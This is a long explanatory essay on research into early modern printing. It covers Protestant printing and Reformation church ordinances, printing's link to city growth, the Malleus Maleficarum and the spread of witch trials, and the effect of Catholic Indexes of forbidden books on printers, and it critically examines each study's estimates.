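Protestant cities wrote the new religion into law through church ordinances, which reformers drew up with city councils from the 1520s onwards. The ordinances changed how people worshipped and committed cities to public education and social welfare. In separate work, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran found that the Reformation increased the number of German schools in Protestant printing cities relative to Catholic ones.

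Dittmar and Seabold used a 21-volume collection of the texts to identify which of the 191 cities passed such a law between 1521, when the first appeared, and 1554, the year before the Peace of Augsburg. Before 1517, cities that later passed a law had printed much the same mix of religious works as the others, but the two groups diverged in the 1520s. Within the cities that passed one, the Protestant share of religious printing rose in the years before the law and was stable afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that printers simply followed the law, but printers and lawmakers could both have followed public opinion.

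The researchers counted only Protestant editions printed up to 1521, to measure exposure to Protestant ideas before councils could do much to control it. That was the year Nuremberg's council first pressed printers not to publish Lutheran tracts. In the plain regression, a city one standard deviation higher on this measure was six to nine percentage points more likely to pass an ordinance.

They then used printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517 to isolate differences in Protestant output that did not come from local opinion. These estimates imply the following effects of doubling a city's Protestant output:

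| Controls, besides the earlier number of firms | Strength of the instrument (F-statistic) | Change in the chance of an ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | +19 points |
| City size | 14.1 | +15 points |
| City size and other characteristics | 4.5 | +24 points |
| All of these and region | 2.6 | +12 points, not statistically significant |

One printer's death in the decade before the Reformation raised the city's chance of later passing an ordinance by 10 to 22 percentage points, depending on the controls. This range comes from multiplying the estimates from the two stages.

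This is the clearest evidence in the literature that printing changed politics, because the outcome is a dated law passed by a particular city and the design doesn't depend on distance from Mainz. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. With all the controls, the instrument's F-statistic falls far below the traditional minimum of 10, because few neighbouring cities differed in whether a printer had died. The plain regression implies that doubling Protestant output raised the chance of an ordinance by only about four to six percentage points. Using printers' deaths as the instrument gives a larger estimate, perhaps because the deaths broke up cartels, because the plain regression measures exposure to Protestant ideas poorly, or because a weak instrument can produce large estimates by chance.

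These figures come from a conference draft marked as preliminary. The latest version, *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019), is a discussion paper from the London School of Economics. Its abstract reports the same links between competition, Protestant content and institutional change, and again uses printers' deaths to confirm them. Its entry in RePEc, an index of economics research, lists no journal version.

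### What "60 per cent faster" means

The best-known estimate of printing's economic benefits, from the abstract of Dittmar's 2011 article, is that cities where printers set up presses in the 1400s grew 60 per cent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Dittmar measured growth by population, as a sign of prosperity, because there are no figures for income per head by city. Deaths outnumbered births in early modern cities, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who usually came for wages and opportunities.

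He measured growth as the natural logarithm of a city's population in 1600 divided by its population in 1500. An extra 0.19 on this scale, or 0.19 log points, means that the city ended up about 21 per cent larger than it otherwise would have been (e^0.19 ≈ 1.21). He estimated the effect of a press in several ways:

| Method | Cities | Extra growth, 1500–1600 (log points) | Population in 1600, compared with no press |
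|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with controls | 495 | 0.19 | 21% larger |
| Difference-in-differences | 202 | 0.34 | 40% larger |
| Distance from Mainz as an instrument | 410 | 0.58 | 79% larger |

The 60 per cent figure does not appear in the body of the article. It is probably the 0.58 log points rounded and read as a percentage. Dittmar's conclusion gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points.

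Dittmar's regression controlled for each city's starting population, country, access to rivers and seas, and Roman origins, and for whether it had a university, was a capital or had institutions that protected property. Cities that adopted the press had not grown significantly faster than others between 1400 and 1500, before printing could have had much effect, which makes it less likely that printers chose cities that were already booming. However, *Tradition Meets Innovation* (Wegmueller and Sussman, 2025) found that in the Holy Roman Empire, the predicted rate of adopting the press was more than twice as high in cities with many monasteries as in cities with few, and Dittmar did not control for monasteries.

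The largest estimate is the weakest, because its standard error of 0.29 means the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a press tripling a city's population. It also depends on the instrument that Zhao criticised, though Dittmar found no significant effect when using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead.

The advantage of press cities also varied widely from place to place. Dittmar estimated it separately for ports and inland cities. Among 45 ports, 16 of which had early presses, it was 1.39 log points, or a fourfold difference in population. Among 157 inland cities it was 0.10 and statistically insignificant. He argued that ports could make the most of new commercial skills because they had cheap transport by water. He may be right, but the overall result still depends heavily on 16 cities. Germany and Italy contained 61 of the 135 press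 cities, yet in the raw figures, weighted by population, press cities there grew only 0.04 and 0.02 log points more, respectively, than other cities in the same country. In the Netherlands, press cities grew more slowly than the rest.

### New growth or migration between cities?

Dittmar calculated that printing accounted for 18 per cent of European city growth between 1500 and 1600 using his regression estimate, and 68 per cent using his instrumental-variable estimate. He got the lower figure by multiplying the estimated effect by the share of cities with presses, then dividing by average growth (0.19 × 135/495 ≈ 0.05, against 0.27). Both figures assume that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them. He gave evidence for this assumption in an appendix, but comparing cities with and without presses cannot test it.

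Suppose two cities each have 10,000 people, and 1,000 move from the one without a press to the one with it. The populations are now 9,000 and 11,000. The press city has grown 0.20 log points more than the other, about the same as Dittmar's regression estimate, but their combined population has not changed. If the migrants had come from the countryside instead, the urban population would have grown, but the country would be richer only if the migrants produced more in the city than on the land.

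Cities without presses grew by an average of 0.07 log points in the sixteenth century, weighted by size, so they were not simply losing people to cities with presses. They might have grown more without competition from those cities. Or they may have gained from books printed nearby, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of printing. Economists looking for an effect on the productivity or income of whole economies had found little, and one of them, Gregory Clark, called it unmeasurably small. Dittmar's study is good evidence that cities with presses did better than others, but it does not establish how much richer printing made Europe.

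The advantage also shrank over time. Between 1500 and 1800, the raw growth advantage of press cities over other cities was only 0.07 log points, and by 1800 German press cities had fallen behind. The Thirty Years War (1618–1648) had depopulated many of them and cut the output of German presses by roughly 80 per cent. Dittmar treated these losses as connected to printing, because the war was partly religious and presses had helped spread the Reformation. Some of the economic gains may therefore have been lost to conflicts that printing helped cause.

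### Which books went with growth

The books most closely linked to growth were merchants' manuals, which taught readers to calculate interest, convert currencies, divide profits and keep accounts. The first known printed mathematics text, the Treviso Arithmetic of 1478, was for young people going into trade, and the first published description of double-entry bookkeeping followed in 1494. Other manuals explained the bill of exchange, which let merchants settle debts in distant cities without sending coins. Business practice changed along with the books. The Antwerp cloth merchant Frans de Pape, for example, switched from Roman to Arabic numerals in the 1560s.

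Dittmar and Seabold matched a catalogue of 1,151 such manuals, printed between 1474 and 1600, to the city records. In a regression on 239 cities that included both manuals and books of all kinds, doubling the number of manuals was associated with a population about 12 per cent larger in 1600. Doubling the total number of books was associated with almost no difference. Many of the other books were religious, and Dittmar had already suggested in 2011 that Protestant presses concentrated on propaganda with no immediate economic use.

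Manuals were less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly 299,000 editions in the data, so they are unlikely to have caused this much city growth on their own. They may instead have been a sign of thriving commercial cities, where printers could sell them. To separate these explanations, the researchers again used deaths, this time of printers who had produced manuals. These deaths drew in new printers of manuals and increased the supply. In these estimates, each additional manual published over the century was associated with 0.7 to 2.5 per cent more population growth, while the deaths of other printers had little effect on growth. But a growing city could also have attracted more manual printers, and so had more deaths among them.

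The study therefore also covers individual careers, using a biographical dictionary of notable Germans and 65 cities. In cities where a manual printer died, the generation that turned 20 in the decade of the death produced 0.74 more notable people in occupations outside the Church and the nobility, compared with an average of 0.40 per city and decade. The death had no significant effect on the number of notable clergy and nobles. People who turned 30 in that decade showed no gain either, which suggests that the death came before the improvement. Some estimates for people born in that decade or later are larger than 0.74, but all are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the data do not show how long the benefit lasted.

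## A printed manual and the witch trials

The manuals that Dittmar and Seabold linked to city growth taught merchants to keep accounts. Printers of the same period also sold a manual for convicting witches, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches") by Heinrich Kramer, a German Dominican friar and inquisitor. The historian Brian Levack estimates that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Ordinary people had long believed in witches, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities seldom acted on their accusations, and in 1258 Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to prevent such prosecutions.

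### What Kramer taught judges

Kramer wrote the *Malleus* after losing a case. In 1485 he accused Helena Scheuberin of witchcraft. She was the wife of a prosperous citizen of Innsbruck, and she had mocked him and refused to attend his sermons. As Millar and Spinks (2026) recount in *The book that taught us to think of witches as women*, a senior official stopped him when he began asking about her sexual history. The trial collapsed and Kramer had to leave the city. He finished the book in 1486, and a press in Speyer was selling it by 1487.

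In the theological part of the book, Kramer argued that witches had made a pact with the devil and belonged to a conspiracy against Christian society, so witchcraft was a heresy that deserved death. Other writers had already said much of this. Johannes Nider's *Formicarius*, printed in 1475, also discussed witches, but Nider wanted better religious instruction and gave no directions for a trial.

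In the *Malleus*, Kramer told secular magistrates as well as churchmen how to recognise witches, when and where witches met, and how to investigate, question and convict them. He and later manual writers told judges that the danger justified methods that ordinary law restricted or forbade, including torture, hearsay evidence, testimony about dreams and indefinite detention. Luther's pamphlets were meant to change readers' minds, whereas the *Malleus* was a long Latin book for officials, and a magistrate who already feared witches could use it to run a case from the first accusation to the sentence. It also helped him justify the prosecution, because Kramer printed it with a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, part of which Kramer is thought to have forged.

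Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions of the manual by 1650. About half appeared by 1520 and the rest between 1574 and 1620, when most other witch-hunting manuals had only one edition. More than 800 copies survive.

### Editions, neighbours and first trials

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether these editions helped to spread the trials. They followed 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1650 and recorded the year of each city's first witch trial. About a quarter of the cities held one. Each city left the sample after its first trial, because the study was about what made cities start holding them. In an average year, roughly one in 900 of the cities that had not yet held a trial held its first.

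They took the editions from the Universal Short Title Catalogue and measured exposure to them in two ways. The first is the number of editions printed anywhere in the previous ten years. The second gives more weight to nearby editions by dividing each one by the square root of its distance from the city, so an edition from four times as far away counts half as much. They built the same two measures for people tried in other cities and for battles between Catholics and Protestants. They also mapped the trade routes between cities and controlled for the weather and the type of local government.

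The table converts their main estimates into odds ratios. A value of 2 means that the odds of a first trial doubled, and 0.5 means that they halved. For the counts and the trade links, the values compare a city one standard deviation above the average with a city at the average. Given their model, each range has an 89 per cent probability of containing the true value.

| Factor | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | Range |
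|---|---|---|
| *Malleus* editions printed anywhere, past ten years | 1.30 | 1.03–1.73 |
| The same, weighted by nearness | 0.88 | 0.63–1.07 |
| People tried anywhere, past ten years | 0.35 | 0.23–0.52 |
| The same, weighted by nearness | 3.4 | 2.5–4.7 |
| Number of direct trade links | 1.27 | 1.12–1.45 |
| Religious battles anywhere, past ten years | 3.6 | 2.1–6.3 |
| The same, weighted by nearness | 0.20 | 0.08–0.45 |
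| Free or imperial city | 4.8 | 1.8–12.8 |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 0.12 | 0.04–0.32 |

Going from about one recent edition of the *Malleus* to about three raised the odds of a first trial by 30 per cent, which would take the yearly chance from one in 900 to about one in 700. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call this association modest. Adding nine other witch-hunting manuals to the count did not change the association. They also counted editions over five and over twenty years, and concluded that a new edition had no immediate effect. Officials seem to have needed years to read the book and discuss it before they acted.

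The influence of neighbours looks much stronger, but the two estimates for earlier trials have to be read together. If both measures rise by one standard deviation, the odds go up by only about 20 per cent (0.35 × 3.4 ≈ 1.2). A general increase in witch-hunting therefore made little difference to a city unless the trials were close by.

### How far the edition counts can be trusted

The number of editions printed anywhere is the same for every city in a given year, so the 30 per cent figure comes from comparing years. Cities were more likely to hold a first trial after a decade in which printers had issued more copies of the *Malleus*, but anything else that changed at the same time could produce this pattern. Nearness to the places of printing, which does differ between cities, shows no link with trials.

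Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that books travel, so distance from the press is a poor guide to who read them. This is reasonable, but it weakens their answer to another objection. Printers may have reissued the *Malleus* because people were already worried about witches, in which case the worry caused both the editions and the trials. The researchers answer that local demand cannot explain the printing, because only five of the nine cities that printed the book held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. But if the book sold across the whole Empire, printers would have cared about demand there, not only in their own cities. The study has nothing like the printers' deaths that Dittmar and Seabold used to get round this problem.

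The editions and the trials also don't line up in time. Half the editions came out by 1520, when courts across Europe were trying very few people for witchcraft. From about 1531 to 1573 the count of editions from the previous ten years is zero, yet the number of defendants rose sharply from about 1555, and the town of Wiesensteig held a large hunt in 1562–63. The use of old copies may explain this mismatch. The *Malleus* was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries by the 1520s, and an official in 1560 could consult a copy from 1490. A count of recent editions misses this use, so it may understate the book's influence as easily as overstate it.

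Documents give more direct evidence that officials used the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 while considering charges against local people, and the authorities at Trier relied on it explicitly in the early 1580s. Charles V's criminal code of 1532, the Carolina, made harmful magic a capital crime throughout the Empire, and Levack counts it among the laws the *Malleus* influenced.

People also carried the method without the book. In 1484, before he wrote it, Kramer went to Ravensburg at the invitation of a local chaplain and secured the conviction and execution of two women. The chaplain then moved to nearby Isny and promoted a hunt in which courts tried and executed dozens. After 1600, travelling "witch commissioners" with legal training took over trials from local courts. *A witchcraft triangle* traces the same ideas about the devil from Trier to North Berwick in Scotland and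 then Vardø in northern Norway, through both writing and speech. The neighbour effect may include all of this. It may also include things nearby cities shared, such as a ruler or a bad harvest, which is the problem Zhao raised about distance.

### Competition between the churches

Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, explain the hunts without the *Malleus*. They argue that before the Reformation, the Catholic Church had few rivals and could destroy those it had. Once Protestants had won over rulers and townspeople in much of Europe, neither side could suppress the other there, so both had to attract followers. Churches prosecuted witches to advertise that they could protect people from Satan. Where the Catholic Church remained secure, as in Spain and Italy, it used inquisitions against heretics and had little need of witch trials.

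To test this, they collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. No one has figures for the share of Catholics and Protestants in each place, so they used 424 battles in the wars of religion as a measure of competition. They then compared countries decade by decade from 1500 to 1699. Each additional battle in a country and decade was associated with about 8 per cent more defendants. When they allowed for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all of them, this fell to about 3 per cent, or roughly a third more defendants for every ten battles. Using 250-kilometre squares instead of countries gave 6 per cent per battle. Battles in the following two decades did not predict trials, which is reassuring because a later battle cannot cause an earlier trial. Cold weather is a popular explanation, since people blamed witches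 for ruined harvests, but it had no significant effect. Low income and weak government had some effect, but less consistently than battles.

The broad chronology fits Leeson and Russ's theory well. Trials began to increase in the 1520s, surged after the Peace of Augsburg gave Lutherans legal protection in 1555, and fell after the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religious map of the Empire in 1648. But trials peaked around 1590 and 1610, when there were relatively few religious battles. Leeson and Russ describe those years as a cold war in which the two sides were forming alliances, which may be right, but a count of battles cannot measure it. The theory also fits some countries poorly. Switzerland had four of the battles and 9,796 of the defendants, while the Netherlands had 54 battles and 369 defendants. Battles also brought soldiers, taxes and hunger, so a correlation between battles and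 trials may not reflect religious rivalry alone.

The two accounts can both be true because they mostly answer different questions. Leeson and Russ estimate how many people a country prosecuted in a decade, and Doten-Snitker and colleagues estimate when a city began prosecuting. A church that wanted to advertise its power over the devil still needed a procedure for finding witches, and Kramer had supplied one that both Catholics and Protestants took up. Some evidence supports both accounts. At Christmas 1628, Protestants at Wertheim petitioned their count for more prosecutions and cited the example of Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg. They may have been competing with their neighbours, learning from them, or both.

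The studies conflict on one point. When Doten-Snitker and colleagues included religious battles in their model, first trials were more common in decades with many battles, as the competition theory predicts, but less common in the cities closest to the fighting. They suggest that religious change caused both the wars and the trials. Alternatively, cities with an army nearby may have had no working court available for witch trials. Doten-Snitker and colleagues took their trial data from Leeson and Russ, so gaps in those records affect both results. The Rhineland, for example, may be over-represented.

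### The courts that used it

According to *Persecution of witches*, in the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, an online encyclopedia of Bavarian history, a large hunt required a local population that demanded prosecutions and local judges who cooperated without much supervision from their ruler. Accusations usually came from neighbours or relatives, and in some places people rioted or lynched suspects when officials refused to act. Large hunts were rare in secular territories where several levels of trained lawyers oversaw the local courts. Kramer had met this obstacle at Innsbruck, where a single official stopped him.

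Nuremberg's council had consulted the *Malleus*, and in 1494 Anton Koberger, the most important printer in northern Europe, published an edition in the city. Yet Nuremberg is known to have executed only 17 people for witchcraft between 1471 and 1692. Würzburg, about 90 kilometres away, executed at least 376, nearly all of them in two short periods between 1616 and 1630. At least 445 were executed in Zeil am Main, where the bishop of Bamberg's officials burned many of their victims. The Historisches Lexikon Bayerns suggests that the councils of imperial cities saw what was happening in the bishops' territories and recognised how easily denunciations could get out of hand.

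This is compatible with the finding that free and imperial cities had almost five times the odds of holding a first trial, because that study counts a single prosecution the same way as the beginning of a massacre. Self-governing cities could start a trial on their own authority, and many did, but their courts usually stopped after a few cases. The spread of trials and the number of deaths therefore had partly different causes, and the link with editions of the *Malleus* concerns only the spread.

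Courts also differed in how often they executed the people they tried. Geneva executed 68 of 318 defendants (21 per cent) between 1537 and 1662, according to the University of Oregon's *Trends in Witch Prosecution*. Courts in the neighbouring Pays de Vaud, which was also Protestant, executed 90 of 102 (88 per cent) between 1537 and 1630. Leeson and Russ point to torture as the likely reason for so many deaths in Vaud. Torture also produced new suspects, because judges pressed each prisoner to name the others she had seen at the witches' gatherings. A court that followed Kramer's advice on torture could therefore turn one accusation into dozens.

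Printers also published arguments against these methods. In 1489 the lawyer Ulrich Molitor warned that confessions under torture were often false, and his treatise was reissued frequently in the 1490s, alongside the *Malleus*. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee attacked the trials in his *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631. By then the hunts at Würzburg and Bamberg were ending, partly because the war had reached southern Germany and the accusations had begun to threaten the ruling families. The emperor and the imperial courts also ordered judges to follow normal procedure and forbade them to treat witchcraft as an exceptional crime, which removed the legal basis for the shortcuts that Kramer had recommended. Johann Philipp von Schönborn, who became bishop of Würzburg in 1642, later banned witch-hunting in his territories over the protests of some of his towns. People there who accused a neighbour of witchcraft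 could then be taken to court for defamation.

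## Did the Indexes of forbidden books stop the printing of banned authors?

After a Catholic authority put an author on an Index, printers in the surrounding region published that author less often, but in most places they did not stop. The main evidence comes from the economists Sascha Becker, Francisco Pino and Jordi Vidal-Robert, who followed banned authors through the Universal Short Title Catalogue. They issued the study as a discussion paper, *Freedom of the Press?* (2021), and revised it for a seminar at the University of Barcelona (2023). The two versions report the same main estimates for authors but very different percentages based on them, and their results for printers differ at least tenfold. The study's RePEc entry lists only working papers from 2021 and no journal article.

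### Who could ban a book

Popes tried to control printing long before anyone drew up a full list of forbidden books. In 1479 Sixtus IV authorised the rector of the University of Cologne to punish people who printed or sold heretical books. In 1501 Alexander VI put bishops and inquisitors in charge of stopping such printing in Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. From 1521, Emperor Charles V announced forbidden works on posters in the Low Countries.

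The Indexes were more systematic, because their compilers tried to list all the forbidden works, authors and printers that mattered in one country. The University of Paris, whose authority came from the king, updated its 1544 list five times and had issued more than 500 condemnations by 1556. The University of Louvain published a list in 1546 on Charles V's instructions, covering books in Latin, French and Flemish. The Inquisitions of Portugal and Spain began issuing their own lists in 1547 and 1551, respectively.

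The Roman Index of 1559 condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion, and the censors listed them only because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly. The revised list of 1564 won more acceptance in Italy and included ten rules for controlling printing. According to Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books*, a Vatican department called the Congregation of the Index took charge of the list in 1571.

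Rome considered the list binding on all Catholics, whether or not their rulers accepted it. Bavaria, Portugal and the Habsburg Netherlands adopted it by edict, but France and most of Germany did not. Spain adopted the ten rules but left the choice of books to its own Inquisition. In practice, a Roman condemnation had force outside Italy only after a local authority repeated it.

Enforcement also varied. Venetian officials inspected books at the customs house and in shops and storehouses, fined anyone who held banned volumes, and burned the books. The Holy Roman Empire had too many separate governments for that kind of supervision. In 1582 the bishop of Vienna advised allowing books from Munich, Ingolstadt and Cologne and forbidding those from Wittenberg and Tübingen. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in Rome in 1600, but many authors and printers went unpunished. Protestants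 sometimes reprinted the lists to embarrass the censors. According to the University of Notre Dame, for example, Thomas Portau's press at Saumur in France reissued a Spanish Index in 1601 with an essay about the harmless books on it.

### Matching 2,118 authors to the catalogue

Becker and colleagues took the names of banned authors from the historian J. M. de Bujanda's modern edition of the sixteenth-century Indexes. It lists 2,118 authors in 2,953 entries, 835 of which are pseudonyms or alternative spellings. They searched the catalogue for these people as authors, editors and translators, and checked uncertain matches by hand. They attributed 95,939 of the 709,986 editions printed between 1452 and 1650, or 13.5 per cent, to indexed authors.

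Far fewer editions than that were forbidden. Historians at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona count 6,311 editions that the Indexes affected between 1544 and 1596, from 1,354 printers in 193 cities (*Good Books and Bad Books*). Becker and colleagues counted everything by anyone an Index named, because titles vary so much between editions and translations that matching them would have caused too many errors. About 65 per cent of indexed authors had all their works banned, so for them this method makes little difference, but for the rest it counts lawful books as forbidden. Some censors listed Aristotle and Cicero because a Protestant had written the preface to one of their books.

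The study also leaves out banned books without a named author, of which the Barcelona historians count more than a thousand. One was *Lazarillo de Tormes*, a Spanish story that mocks the clergy. According to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), printers in three Spanish towns and Antwerp published it in 1554, and the Spanish Inquisition banned it in 1559.

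The researchers then paired each author who had at least 25 editions with every printing city within 500 kilometres of the place that issued an Index. They did this for each of the three decades before and after the Index. For Paris this gives about 1.5 million combinations, such as Calvin in Lyon in 1544–1553. A writer working with a translator counts as a separate author. The regression is a difference-in-differences:

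chance of being printed = β × (indexed author, after the Index) + author + city + decade + city's total printing

The outcome is 1 if a printer in that city issued at least one edition of the author in that decade, and 0 otherwise. The author term accounts for differences in popularity between authors, the city term for lasting differences between cities, and the decade term for changes that affected every author. β is the change in an indexed author's chance of being printed, compared with the change for authors not named in that Index.

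### Results for nine Indexes

Before the Paris Index of 1544, the authors it named had a 6.6 per cent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards, the chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or 23 per cent of the starting level. The table gives the same calculation for all nine Indexes, using the estimates and starting levels in the 2023 draft. "Weak" marks results significant only at the 10 per cent level.

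| Index | Chance of being printed, before | Change (points) | Change relative to the starting level | The same for the number of editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.6% | −1.5 | −23% | −32% (weak) |
| Louvain, 1546 | 6.3% | −1.3 | −21% | −32% (not significant) |
| Portugal, 1547 | 0.9% | −0.3 | −33% (not significant) | −43% (not significant) |
| Venice, 1549 | 5.7% | −1.4 | −25% | −32% (weak) |
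| Spain, 1551 | 0.8% | −0.2 | −25% | −29% (weak) |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.5% | −0.5 | −33% (weak) | −39% (not significant) |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 4.1% | −0.4 | −10% (not significant) | −6% (not significant) |
| Parma, 1580 | 2.6% | −0.6 | −23% | −27% |
| Munich, 1582 | 3.8% | −0.3 | −8% (not significant) | −10% (weak) |

The percentages for Portugal, Spain and Rome are rough because they are calculated from very small rounded numbers. The results for Paris, Louvain, Venice and Parma are the most reliable, since the fall in the chance of being printed is statistically significant whether the researchers compare one, two or three decades before and after. The results for the number of editions are less certain. Most show a fall of about 30 per cent, but only Parma's is significant at the 5 per cent level.

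The data for Portugal are compatible with anything from a large fall to a small rise. Printers there and in neighbouring Spain, which makes up much of the circle around Lisbon, had hardly published the banned authors before the bans.

Becker and colleagues report no effect in Spain, although their table shows a small, statistically significant fall. Their explanation is that the Inquisition, founded in 1478, had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades before it issued a list. It acted against the works of the humanist Erasmus in the 1520s and 1530s. Spanish printers never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period. Paper was also expensive and the printing industry was young, so printers had commercial reasons to avoid risky books. If earlier prosecutions had already frightened printers, a difference-in-differences estimate would be close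 to zero even though censorship was working.

### Why one version says two-thirds

The 2021 paper reports a fall of about two-thirds after the Paris Index, and the 2023 draft reports a fall of 23 per cent. Both use the same estimate of 1.5 percentage points, but the 2021 paper divides it by a starting level of 2.3 per cent (1.5 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 65%) and the 2023 draft divides it by 6.6 per cent (1.5 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 23%). Both introductions also state that the number of books by forbidden authors fell by more than two-thirds relative to books by other authors. Neither set of tables contains a separate measurement of this fall. The statement appears to repeat the older calculation, and the researchers left it in the introduction when they revised the rest.

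The higher starting level is more credible. Both versions include a check that also counts authors who appeared only in later editions of an Index. Adding them should change the average, and in the 2023 draft the starting level for Paris does fall, from 6.6 to 5.2 per cent. In the 2021 paper it stays at 2.3 per cent, so that average probably describes some other group of authors. The 2021 starting levels also give implausible results elsewhere. In the territory of Venice, for example, the estimated fall of 3.0 points is larger than the starting level of 1.9 per cent.

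The best available estimate for the Paris Index is that the chance of a given city printing a given banned author fell by about a quarter. The number of editions fell by perhaps a third. Neither figure measures the fall in Europe's total output of banned books, because the regression gives a small town with one press the same weight as the city of Paris.

### Where the bans worked best

Becker and colleagues divided the cities by whether they lay inside the state that had issued the Index. Apart from Antwerp, where neither estimate is significant, the results were:

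| Index | Inside the state | Outside the state |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 6.5%, down 2.1 points (−32%) | 6.6%, down 1.3 points (−20%) |
| Louvain, 1546 | 3.6%, down 2.5 points (−69%) | 6.8%, down 1.0 point (−15%, weak) |
| Venice, 1549 | 3.2%, down 3.0 points (−94%) | 6.1%, down 1.2 points (−20%) |
| Rome, 1559 | 1.0%, down 0.4 points (−40%) | 1.6%, down 0.5 points (not significant) |
| Parma, 1580 | 0.8%, down 0.7 points (−88%) | 2.8%, down 0.5 points (−18%) |
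| Munich, 1582 | 0.9%, down 1.2 points | 4.0%, down 0.2 points (not significant) |

In Venetian territory and around Parma, the fall was nearly as large as the starting level, so printing of banned authors may almost have ended. In Bavaria the fall was larger than the starting level, which is possible because the regression measures it against the level banned authors would have reached had they followed the same trend as others, and that trend may have been upwards.

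Becker and colleagues conclude that Indexes were effective only in the jurisdiction that issued them. Their figures are less clear-cut, since printing of banned authors also declined outside the issuing state after the Indexes of Paris, Venice and Parma. Other censors may have caused part of this decline. The circle around Paris includes Louvain, which issued its own Index two years later, so the regression may attribute some of Louvain's effect to Paris.

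The pattern was similar for distance. After the Paris Index, the chance of being printed fell by 2.3 points in cities within 250 kilometres and by 1.3 points in cities further away. For Louvain, the figures were 2.3 and 0.7. Most of the differences between near and far cities are not statistically significant. In a magazine article about the study, *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), the researchers suggested that distant printers may not have known about a ban, or that local authorities may have enforced it less.

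They also tested whether printers obeyed out of piety. With no surveys of religious belief from the sixteenth century, they used the share of places within 20 kilometres of each city that were named after a saint. In cities with an above-average share, the chance fell by 2.0 points after the Paris Index, compared with an insignificant 0.9 points in the others. The Louvain, Venice and Munich Indexes showed the same pattern, but the Parma Index did not. The measure is crude. Places named after saints are far more common in France than in northern Germany, so it may partly separate Catholic regions from Protestant ones, or places where the censors had power from places where they had none.

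Printing fell about as much for authors with a single forbidden title as for those whose entire work was forbidden, except under the Louvain Index, where a total ban had a larger effect. Printers may have avoided even the lawful books of listed authors. The effect on Protestant reformers is less clear. In the 2023 draft, printing of their work fell after almost every Index. In the 2021 paper, the researchers compared indexed reformers only with reformers not on the Index, and found no effect from the Roman Index of 1559 onwards. By then, printers may have been dropping Protestant authors whether or not they were listed. The Roman and Parma Indexes still reduced the printing of other authors, whom the researchers interpret as dissenters within the Catholic Church.

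### Lyon, Holland and London

Historians had long thought that the bans moved the book trade as well as shrinking it. George Haven Putnam wrote in his 1906 history of Church censorship that the Paris Indexes moved business from printers in Paris to those in Lyon, Montpellier and other provincial towns, where the Paris theologians could not enforce their rules. He also reported that printing increased in Holland, where Protestantism was gaining ground. The Barcelona historians write that uncorrected banned books stopped appearing within each Index's jurisdiction. Those books could still have appeared elsewhere.

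According to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*, forbidden books, such as a popular Spanish prayer book of 1560, went underground or came from presses that the censors could not reach. Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar, wrote a hostile history of the Council of Trent that came out in London under a pen name. The article *Beyond Sarpi* is about how Italians read prohibited books about the Council despite the ban.

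The regressions neither confirm nor rule out that the Paris ban moved the printing of banned authors abroad. After the ban, these authors became less likely to be printed in the surrounding foreign cities, compared with other authors, which is evidence against a shift to most of those cities. But the outcome records only whether a city printed an author at all, so it would not change if Geneva was already printing Calvin and then doubled its output. The count of editions would include that increase, but the researchers did not break that result down by jurisdiction. The sample also leaves out likely destinations more than 500 kilometres from Paris, such as Montpellier and Wittenberg, though it includes Lyon, Geneva and Amsterdam. A few cities could therefore have taken over much of the trade while the average city became less likely to print banned authors.

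The 2021 paper also maps 6,853 editions of Luther. After the Roman Index of 1564, the average place of printing was about 75 kilometres further north and 11 kilometres further east. Becker and colleagues present this as suggestive evidence that Catholic censorship changed where printers worked. But they have no comparison group, and northern Germany was firmly Lutheran by 1564, so printing there might have grown without any Index.

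### Trends before the bans

The design assumes that indexed and other authors would have followed parallel trends without the ban. This assumption would fail if censors chose authors at the height of their popularity, who would probably have declined anyway. The researchers therefore estimated the gap between the two groups for every decade before and after each Index. For Paris, Louvain and Venice, the gap was steady beforehand and widened gradually afterwards, as one would expect if the ban caused the fall.

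Indexed authors were losing ground before the Rome and Parma Indexes, so those estimates may include a decline that had already begun. They were gaining ground before the Antwerp and Munich Indexes, which helps to explain why those results look weak over three decades. When the researchers compared only one decade on each side of the ban, the falls were significant, at 0.7 points for Antwerp and 0.4 for Munich. Using five-year periods instead of decades, they concluded that the assumption failed only for Parma, but the effects after the ban were significant only for Paris, Louvain and Venice.

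Decade-long periods also make it difficult to separate the effect of an Index from that of other events. The three decades after the Paris Index of 1544 include five later editions of that Index and the French Wars of Religion, which began in 1562. War and persecution could have reduced Protestant printing in France even without an Index. In the Holy Roman Empire, the share of printing by indexed authors fell sharply in Catholic cities after about 1550, but it also declined in Protestant cities, where the Indexes had no force. Some of the later fall may therefore be due to the ageing of a generation of authors. To allow for this, the researchers let authors who had first appeared in print earlier follow a different trend, and the estimate for Paris changed only from 1.5 to 1.3 points.

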